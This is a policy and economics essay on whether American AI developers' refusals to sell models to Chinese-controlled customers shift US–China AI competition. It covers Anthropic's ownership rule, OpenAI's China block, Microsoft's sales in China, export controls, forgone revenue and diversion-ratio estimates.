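# Can AI companies' own decisions to sell or withhold models abroad shift US–China AI competition?

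## How are AI models sold abroad, and what would count as shifting the competition?

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Its abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on very large amounts of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A handful of American companies make the most capable models and sell access to them in most of the world. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not offer its products in China. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced in September 2025 that it would also refuse to serve Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. American law mostly does not require either company to impose these restrictions.

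Whether a company's refusal to sell a model abroad changes how well the United States and China do in AI depends on what the refused customer can get instead and on what counts as doing well.

### The companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names three American companies that do most of the competing at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes Gemini. It also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American firms with their own models.

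China's field is far more crowded than America's. The developers best known abroad are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Alibaba (which makes Qwen), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have model families, and newcomers keep arriving, some from unrelated industries. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Gul thinks this spread is partly a strength, since China would stay at the frontier even if one or two firms failed. The number of developers also matters when one refuses to sell, because a customer turned away by one American developer can try two others of about the same rank, then many Chinese developers whose models are weaker but in many cases free.

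All of these companies need specialised chips, and the leading designer is the American firm Nvidia. The US government bans the sale of the most advanced American AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The main Chinese alternatives come from Huawei and Cambricon, and Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC and Hua Hong make advanced chips domestically. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Nvidia held 90% or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025, about half of them Huawei's. Individually, Chinese chips still perform worse than Nvidia's. Chinese factories also cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, so they produce fewer working chips and each one costs more.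 Even so, Meituan trained LongCat entirely on Chinese hardware.

### Three ways to reach a customer

A developer can sell the use of a model while keeping the model itself. The customer uses an app, or connects its own software through an API (a programming interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another). The developer's computers process each request and return an answer, and the weights never leave the developer's servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This is the purest form of hosted access, and it gives the seller the most control. The seller can monitor traffic for signs of misuse and end a customer's access at any time. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, and may block or suspend accounts that use the service, or offer it to others, from anywhere else. It also blocks customers who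 pay by methods from unlisted countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

Regional restrictions are hard to enforce because a seller sees an account, a payment card and an internet connection, and has to guess at the person or parent company behind them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions kept using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It responded by barring any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. How well such a rule works depends on how much the seller knows about who owns its customers.

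The second route runs through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and software over the internet and offers other firms' models alongside its own services. Control depends on who operates the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, checks for abuse on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it normally stores all traffic for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but only traffic flagged by an automatic filter for most OpenAI models, and it does not share what it stores with the model's maker. AWS can suspend a customer. A developer therefore depends heavily on AWS to notice if a Bedrock customer is copying its model.

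Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, gives the developer more control. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. According to Microsoft, a buyer needs a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells, and Microsoft's setup kit sends the attestation of the buyer's organisation and country that Anthropic requires. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* points Amazon customers to a similar option, a version that Anthropic operates on Amazon's cloud.

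A developer's models can remain available in a country through a reseller after the developer stops serving users there. When OpenAI prepared to block API users in China in July 2024, Microsoft said nothing had changed on its side, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models, which Microsoft ran in data centres outside the country. Some months later, Microsoft closed the service to individuals on the mainland but kept it for enterprises. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributed the change to local regulatory requirements. When a model is withdrawn from China, therefore, the seller's choice may not be the reason.

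Finally, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that users with enough computing power can then run the model independently of its maker. The developer cannot choose who uses the model, see what they do with it, or take it back. It can only keep the next version closed. However, many users would need to rent a large model from a hosting company. Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026), for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold. A hosting company can refuse a user, but any other host can offer the same model.

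Most of the top American models are closed and many of the top Chinese ones are open, though Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also release some open models. The power to refuse a customer or cut one off later is therefore mainly American. This gives buyers who fear being cut off a reason to consider Chinese models, even though Beijing could one day restrict future releases.

### A company's choice and a government's order

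Withholding is a developer's own choice to refuse customers because of their country or ownership, as Anthropic did in September 2025. When one developer withholds a model, its rivals remain free to sell to those customers. Denial is a government order barring the transfer of a technology to certain foreigners, and it can bind every seller under that government's jurisdiction, with penalties for violations. Evidence that a government embargo worked is therefore weak evidence that a single company's refusal would.

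Chips are a clear example of denial. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips outside the United States and China.

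In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The one major exception to this lack of controls came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored international access to Fable on 1 July. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

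It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that answering a customer's questions is not a release, because the customer never sees the model's weights or code. The department would probably reply that a customer who asks enough questions can copy much of what the model does, so access amounts to release. The essay considers this interpretation strained. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but as of November 2026 it had not become law.

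Company decisions and government decisions are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval rights over the customers for their most advanced systems, so a refusal to sell under those terms is only partly the company's own decision. The government and American developers were also both tightening access in November 2026, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. If Chinese models lose ground over the following year, it will be hard to say which caused it.

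### Whom a refusal touches

The most obvious group is Chinese users, meaning firms, officials and individuals who want the model for their own work, whether in China or in a subsidiary abroad. Refusing them takes away a tool, but it also leaves them as customers for other developers. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), a news report in Free Malaysia Today, credited the absence of American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models such as Alibaba's and Baidu's.

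Chinese developers can use the same service for a different purpose, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns, some of them run through networks of accounts that hide their origin. He also argues that distillation improves a model only up to a point and does not fully explain Chinese progress. A country ban stops developers who sign up openly but does little by itself against those who hide behind other people's accounts, so the seller also has to detect the copying.

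The distinction between users and developers is hard to apply in practice because some customers are both. Meituan delivers food and also trains models, and Alibaba runs shops and a cloud business and also builds Qwen, so a sale to either would supply a rival as well as a user.

Developers seldom name customers in third countries when they refuse to sell, but a refusal can still apply to customers with Chinese owners and worry others. The June 2026 order hit companies in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that France's president responded that European governments cannot rely on AI systems that may vanish from one day to the next. Although the order was a case of denial, a foreign buyer may well draw the same conclusion from a company's own refusals, since the technical means of cutting off a customer are identical.

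### Four measures

The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on the same tests. In April 2026 Chan put it at several months or more, and a November headline in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that it could reach nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, a record low, but that figure measures performance rather than time, so it does not contradict the others. A 3 percent deficit equals three months if the best American score is rising by one percent a month, but a year and a half if scores on a test have nearly topped out and rise by one percent every six months.

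Adoption at home is the extent to which a country's businesses, government and people use AI, whoever made the model. It is worth treating separately because, in Chan's account, Chinese policymakers care less about building the most powerful system than about using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. A country whose models trail by half a year on tests could still benefit more from AI.

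Foreign market share is how use in third countries divides between American and Chinese models, and every available count of it is partial. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads, but that count excludes closed models such as Claude. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers buy access to many models, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi took nearly a fifth of the volume within a year of its first release, but that figure excludes large companies that buy directly from a developer. American companies are well ahead in direct revenue, so which country appears to lead depends on the measure.

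Developers need revenue and computing power to build their next models, and this is where the American lead is widest. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year. The sales that one developer gives up in China may look small next to these sums, but they matter more to a company that depends on selling its models than to one that also earns money from a search engine or an online shop.

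People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which measure matters most. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development soon will care mostly about the capability gap, because a lead of a few months could then become very large. Those who see AI as a technology like electricity will look first at adoption and foreign markets. Here, a company's refusal to sell counts as shifting the competition if it makes at least one of the four measures noticeably different from what it would have been had the company sold.

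Suppose a Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore pays for a hosted American model to help write its code, and its parent company in China trains its own models on the answers. The American developer finds out who owns the firm and closes the account. The parent loses a source of training data, which may widen the capability gap. The firm downloads Qwen instead, so the American developer loses a paying customer and a Chinese model gains a user outside China. The United States is better off on the first measure and worse off on the third and fourth. Now suppose the firm switches to another American developer instead of Qwen. This is backfill, in which a second supplier serves a customer that the first one refused. The parent gets its training data from a different model, and American revenue stays about the same but goes to a different company.

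## What have AI companies decided about foreign customers, and what did it cost them?

Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, a stricter policy than those of its main American rivals. OpenAI and Google sell to some Chinese-owned companies abroad, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to large companies inside China. In the rest of the world, the same developers have mostly been willing to do business, including with governments and investors in the Gulf.

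### OpenAI's exclusion of China

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not list mainland China or Hong Kong among its supported places. In February 2023, Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent, Ant Group and other companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public, as Lu recounts in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. People there still opened accounts through VPNs (services that disguise where an internet connection comes from), and programmers could often reach the API without one, even though the ChatGPT website did not work in China.

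In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would close this gap. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave 9 July as the start date and listed North Korea, Iran and Russia alongside China. OpenAI gave no reason, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted its spokeswoman as saying only that the company was taking further steps to block traffic from regions it did not support. The policy was old, and developers told Lu that the block changed little for them because they already sent their requests through a VPN or through resellers that pool many customers' traffic. Chinese rivals offered free credits to anyone who needed to switch.

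Microsoft treated the same event as a sales opportunity. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers heard the news, its official account on the messaging app WeChat published a step-by-step guide to switching from OpenAI's service to Microsoft's version of it. Lu attributes the difference to incentives. Microsoft's regional teams have sales quotas, while OpenAI was a start-up without any, so it could more easily leave a market for non-commercial reasons.

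### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's rule of 5 September 2025 bars any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported country. The rule's best-known provision, a 50% ownership threshold, is one case of this. A Singapore firm could therefore fall under the rule if a Chinese parent held 45% and appointed the board. The threshold counts shares held by companies, so it is less clear whether the rule covers a start-up that its Chinese founders own personally.

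The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

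Anthropic took longer to enforce its restrictions. Businesses in China, including big technology companies, got around them and kept using Claude, Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. Anthropic later began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves, and soon afterwards the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Around the start of July 2026, Anthropic announced further measures against Chinese workarounds, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. But in its IPO filing that October, it admitted that its compliance measures had not always worked and that outsiders had got past its controls, Zhou notes in *The China Clause* (2026).

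### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared attackers would use the model to break into critical systems. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners that received access to defend their own systems, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

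Anthropic did not choose customers by nationality and turned away nearly all American ones too, so this was not withholding in the sense that matters for China. Still, all eleven named partners are headquartered in the United States, so most foreign organisations had to wait.

The choice was also only partly Anthropic's. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that the White House objected when Anthropic proposed to add about 70 organisations. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department's order against foreign access followed ten days later. Access to later Mythos models has remained limited to vetted organisations, though since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels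 of access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which suggests that a restriction of this sort delays wider access to such capabilities by about a year.

### Sales to Chinese companies

Microsoft has gone furthest in accepting Chinese customers. Ford and Hawkins reported in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, was on track in June 2026 to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, largely using OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff that AI revenue on Azure, its cloud service, was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. That revenue rose 400%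 in the year to June 2024 and about tripled the next year, a roughly fifteenfold increase over two years. It started from a low base, and China brought in only about 1.5% of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on sales in China. It runs OpenAI's models outside the country because of fears of theft. Automated monitoring is used to find customers who build competing products with the models, but Chinese customers get no closer scrutiny than others. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent copying. All four Chinese companies that Ford and Hawkins name train their own models. Ant Group said its core products do not rely on outside models. Much of the companies' spending supports their expansion abroad.

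OpenAI sells directly to some of the same companies elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal despite the listing. OpenAI told the newspaper, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," and said it serves Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. In June, OpenAI had suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation, but it disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

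Google said that its terms forbid distillation and conceded that borders do little to stop a determined user. In March 2026 it announced that it would open Gemini to everyone in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic continued to restrict access, according to Caixin Global (2026).

### Governments, Gulf investors and open models

OpenAI has sought foreign governments as customers. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It presented the programme as a way for countries to build on democratic AI and avoid an authoritarian alternative. The first big project was in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI planned a cluster of data centres (one gigawatt in total, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) with the Emirati AI company G42 and several American firms. The Emirates also agreed to invest in data centres in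 the United States. In July 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government.

Microsoft had entered the Gulf a year earlier, investing $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The deal directly displaced Chinese suppliers, which a refusal to do business could hardly have done.

Anthropic was slower to take Gulf money. It ruled out Saudi investment in 2024, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo published by Wired that the company would seek funds from the Emirates and Qatar. He argued that the region could supply $100 billion or more and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He acknowledged that the returns would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025, the same week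 it banned Chinese-owned customers. The two decisions are consistent if the concern is who uses the model, because a purely financial investor gets no special access to it, but they are harder to reconcile if the concern is doing business with authoritarian states in general.

Meta gave up most of its power to refuse anyone when it published the weights of its Llama models. Llama's licence forbids military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back. Meta did withhold the image-reading Llama 4 models from Europe. Their licence (April 2025) gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the European Union, though such a term mainly stops firms that care about the law.

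### The reasons given and the reasons suspected

In its September 2025 announcement, Anthropic first argued that companies under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It added that these companies' applications could end up serving the Chinese military, and that the companies could use distillation to advance their own models. The ownership test fits the first reason well, since a parent company in Beijing can pass on a government demand to a subsidiary in Singapore as easily as to one in Shanghai. OpenAI puts more weight on whether it can monitor the customer, which is a reasonable defence against copying but offers less protection if the customer's government demands the finished product.

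Critics suspect that developers are really protecting their products from rivals. Anthropic is open about this concern, warning in its announcement that Chinese companies could use Claude to compete globally with American and allied firms. But if this were its only motive, banning only companies that train models would have cost it less. Anthropic also refuses firms that would only use them. In a May 2026 paper, summarised by Sherwood News, it argued that China could gain an advantage over democracies even with slightly weaker models, by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world. Anyone who believes this has a security reason to refuse ordinary Chinese businesses, but refusing them also suits a company that competes with cheap Chinese models.

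The usual explanation for OpenAI's 2024 block is that the company expected regulation. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* pointed out that no government had forced the decision and called it "likely prophylactic". Lu notes that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and that reports of planned export controls on closed models appeared in May, along with a bill to authorise them. The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI would have been acting very early, since more than two years later no general ban on hosted access exists. Lu also considers security. In February 2024 OpenAI had closed accounts that it linked to state-affiliated hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, the same four countries that Caixin Global listed. Without a statement from OpenAI, we can't choose between these explanations, and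 more than one may be true.

Refusing Chinese customers could also help a company win favour in Washington, and Amodei used it this way in February 2026. The Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) was threatening Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In his reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) cited the Chinese revenue Anthropic had given up as evidence that it defended America's lead against its own short-term interest. Six days later the department designated the company a supply chain risk, as Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The refusal therefore won Anthropic little goodwill from the department, but this doesn't show what the company hoped for in September 2025, months before the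 dispute.

The Next Web notes that Anthropic has pressed for broader export controls on AI software. A law against selling to Chinese-owned companies would cost Anthropic little, because it already refuses them, but it would take real business away from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic may well sincerely want such a law and also stand to benefit from it commercially.

### The revenue forgone

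Both public figures for the cost come from Anthropic. One of its executives told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule's effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World. Amodei put the sum at "several hundred million dollars" in a February 2026 statement. Neither figure has a stated time period, and outsiders cannot check either one. It seems reasonable to read them as $200 million to $500 million a year.

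Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion a year, according to its securities filing of November 2026. At that pace, the $200 million to $500 million it gave up was 4% to 9% of its sales. That was a real sacrifice, but an easier one for a company whose annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, by its own figures in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so by then it was taking in $200 million to $500 million every one to three days.

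This second comparison is misleading because the refused customers' spending would have grown too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold between the two dates. If Chinese-owned customers' spending had grown as fast, it would have reached $2.4 billion to $6 billion a year by late 2026. ByteDance's bill at Microsoft suggests that spending in the billions is realistic.

There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Some of the refused companies evaded the ban and kept paying, so Anthropic did not lose all of their revenue. Chinese firms had good domestic models to choose from, so Cook expected the commercial effect to be modest. Allowing for all this, a loss of $1 billion to $4 billion a year by late 2026 seems plausible, or about 1.5% to 6% of Anthropic's sales at that point. This rough estimate depends mostly on how fast the lost customers would have grown.

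OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost by excluding China. The loss was probably smaller than the size of the market suggests, because OpenAI shares some revenue with Microsoft, which continued selling there.

### Does lost revenue weaken American research?

The argument against refusing foreign customers is that refusals erode the American lead they are meant to protect. On this view, sales pay for the enormous amounts of computing power that the best models need, so a developer that turns customers away will have less to spend on its next model. The refused customers' money may even go to a Chinese rival.

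Whether sales pay for research depends on the company. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so sales covered 38% of its costs and it needed investors for the rest. Anthropic relies more on its customers. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion, so its sales have covered most of what it has spent. The argument's premise that sales pay for research therefore holds for Anthropic, at least by 2026.

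But the sums are too small to support the conclusion. Even $4 billion a year is about 3% of the cash Anthropic already has, and its commitments to buy computing power come to roughly $800 billion. Losing that revenue is unlikely to make its models worse. Serving Chinese customers would also have taken computing power away from other customers or research, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has ordered.

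The loss mattered more in September 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and its growth was helping it raise money. Investors had just valued it at $183 billion, about 33 times its annualized sales. At that multiple, an extra $300 million of sales would have added nearly $10 billion to the valuation, and Anthropic could have raised another $700 million on top of its $13 billion by selling the same 7% share of the company. Investors would probably have paid less for Chinese revenue, though, because Washington or Beijing could end it at any time.

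The US loses even less when American competitors pick up the business. The Anthropic executive expected some of it to go to competitors, and any revenue that goes to OpenAI or Microsoft still funds American research.

The argument is much stronger when applied to all foreign business. Amodei's memo put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, at least 25 times the highest estimate above of what Anthropic loses each year by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Government orders could also cost far more than any company's own refusal. After the June 2026 order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, and that foreign customers might gradually move to home-grown models.

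## How can the effect of one seller's refusal be estimated?

A company that refuses a customer knows roughly how much revenue it gives up, but it usually cannot see what the customer does next. The effect of the refusal is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened after a sale. Only one of these takes place, so the other, called the counterfactual, has to be estimated from a model or from similar cases.

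### The argument that someone else will sell

The usual objection to refusing a sale is that several companies make good models. If one turns a customer away, another will sell them a similar one, so the first company only loses money.

The claim that another seller will step in is a prediction about what would happen after a refusal, and it can be partly right. The replacement may be worse, more expensive or slower to arrive. It also matters who sells it, since the Singapore firm could turn to Qwen or to another American developer. Critics of a refusal sometimes argue both that American rivals will make the sale and that China will gain the customer, but a customer that moves all its business to OpenAI has none left to give DeepSeek.

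The argument is much older than AI. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument and notes that politicians commonly use it to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments. He replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral form of the argument in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it anyway. Glover accepts that if refusing changed nothing, someone who judges acts by their consequences would have no reason to refuse. But he thinks it usually changes something. The scientist could do useful work instead, and a refusal on principle might influence colleagues. Small effects can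 also grow in what he calls spirals, as when a party loses votes, looks hopeless and so loses more. Still, he concedes that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job.

Glover is also sceptical of asking "what if everyone did that?", because the consequences of one person's act depend on what others will actually do. Likewise, the effect of all American developers refusing to sell to China is worth knowing, but it is not the effect of one developer refusing alone.

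### Where the customers go

The diversion ratio is the share of a seller's lost customers who go to one particular rival. In the textbook version, which Conlon and Mortimer (2018) set out in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, a seller raises its price slightly and economists count how many of the customers who leave go to each competitor. Competition authorities use the ratio to judge mergers, because two companies that would mostly lose customers to each other are close competitors.

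Unlike a price rise, a refusal removes the product altogether, so the relevant diversion ratio covers everyone who would have bought it, including the most loyal customers. Conlon and Mortimer call this second-choice diversion. Britain's competition authority measures it by asking shoppers where they would go if their store closed, and hospital closures after natural disasters provide similar evidence. In data on American car sales, the share of diverted buyers who would buy no car at all was about 30% lower when a car was withdrawn than when its price rose slightly. Predicting the effect of a refusal from customers' reactions to prices might therefore overstate how many would give up on AI.

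Without such evidence, the simplest assumption is that customers switch to rivals in proportion to the rivals' existing market shares. If seller i has share s_i and rival j has share s_j, then j receives s_j/(1 − s_i) of i's customers. Dividing by 1 − s_i makes the remaining shares add up to 100%. The option of buying nothing counts as one of the rivals.

Suppose that in some third country an American developer, A, has 30% of the potential customers, other American developers have 45%, Chinese developers have 20%, and the remaining 5% buy no model. The numbers are invented. The proportional rule gives these results:

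| | Before | A refuses everyone | All Americans refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Other American developers | 45% | 64% | 0% |
| Chinese developers | 20% | 29% | 80% |
| No purchase | 5% | 7% | 20% |

When A leaves alone, about 19 of its 30 points of market share go to other American developers, 9 go to Chinese developers and 2 go to no one. The total American share falls 11 points, from 75% to 64%, which is only about a third of what A loses. When all the American developers leave, the Chinese share rises by 60 points. A accounts for 40% of American sales here, but its refusal alone produces only a seventh of that rise.

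The market shares have to be those among the refused customers, which may be very different from shares in the whole market. Anthropic's rule of September 2025 applies to Chinese-controlled companies, which presumably use Chinese models more than other firms do. OpenAI and Google also don't offer their direct services on the mainland, so refused customers there have fewer American alternatives. If A had 30% of such a market, other American developers 5% and Chinese developers 60%, with the other 5% of customers buying nothing, 86% of A's lost customers would go to Chinese developers.

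Potential customers who buy nothing are easy to forget because they don't appear in sales data. Vassallo's *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios* shows that ignoring them makes the estimated diversion to rivals significantly too high. In the invented market above, leaving them out raises the Chinese developers' diversion ratio only from 29% to 31%. But in a country where half of the potential customers buy no model and the sellers divide the other half in the same proportions, the ratio is 12.5% with the non-buyers included and still 31% without them.

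### When rival models are poor replacements

The proportional rule holds exactly in the plain logit model, a standard model of consumer choice that assumes all customers have the same tendencies. Real customers differ, so those who chose A are not a random sample of all customers.

Suppose that half the customers in the same invented market want the best model and care little about price. In this group, A has 50%, other American developers 45% and Chinese developers 2%, while 3% buy nothing. The other half shop on price, and there A has 10%, other American developers 45% and Chinese developers 38%, while 7% buy nothing. The overall shares are the same as before. If A leaves and its customers move proportionally within each group, the Chinese share rises to 4% in the first group and 42% in the second, or 23% overall, compared with 29% under the simple rule. Only about a tenth of A's lost customers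 go to Chinese developers, because most of them were in the first group, where few customers choose Chinese models. If A instead sold a cheap model that appealed mainly to the second group, the simple rule would underestimate the Chinese share.

Evidence from the real market suggests that customers see AI models as quite different from each other. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use on the OpenRouter marketplace around several new releases. If customers moved proportionally, a new model would have taken business from every rival according to that rival's size. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell while use of DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Meta's Llama models showed no obvious change. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet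 models in a larger dataset. They also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability but accounted for less than 30% of the text processed. Many customers were evidently paying for something that the tests didn't capture.

The data describe what happens when a new model arrives, so they cannot establish that Anthropic's customers would stay away from Chinese models if Anthropic refused them. A refused customer loses both the new Sonnet and the old one and has to choose among models it previously passed over. The worse these models are as substitutes, the more the refusal harms the customer's own adoption of AI, whichever one it chooses.

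Evidence from retired models is similarly hard to interpret. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications responded when a provider shut down a model they used. Of 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, while about 70% stayed with the old one and 16% added a second provider alongside it. Customers seem reluctant to leave a provider that offers a successor. But a refusal offers no successor, so it would force customers to switch providers, which most of these developers avoided.

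How quickly customers can make that move probably depends on who they are. Among the 170 active users of chat assistants surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the average person used 2.83 assistants and only 17.6% relied on one. People who already use several can replace a lost assistant the same day. Firms are less flexible. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half used a single model in any given month, and that most of those with several still sent over 90% of their requests to one. A firm that loses its main model may have to rewrite instructions and test the replacement on its own tasks.

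The best evidence would come from directly observing what refused customers do. Pontual Ribeiro and Golovanova (2025) developed a method that infers diversion from changes in market shares over time, and they apply it to the exit of international travel-booking platforms, which resembles a refusal. A before-and-after comparison requires that nothing else of similar importance happens to the market at the same time and that the event does not change who appears in the data, as Fradkin explains for his own study. AI refusals tend to violate both conditions, because a strong Chinese model released in the same month would draw customers away regardless of the refusal, and refused customers who turn to resellers or false accounts disappear from the records.

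### How long a refusal delays a rival

The natural way to measure a refusal's effect on the capability gap is by how much it delays a developer. A refusal may keep the developer from copying an American model, but the developer has other ways to reach the same level. Market shares are a poor measure of this gap.

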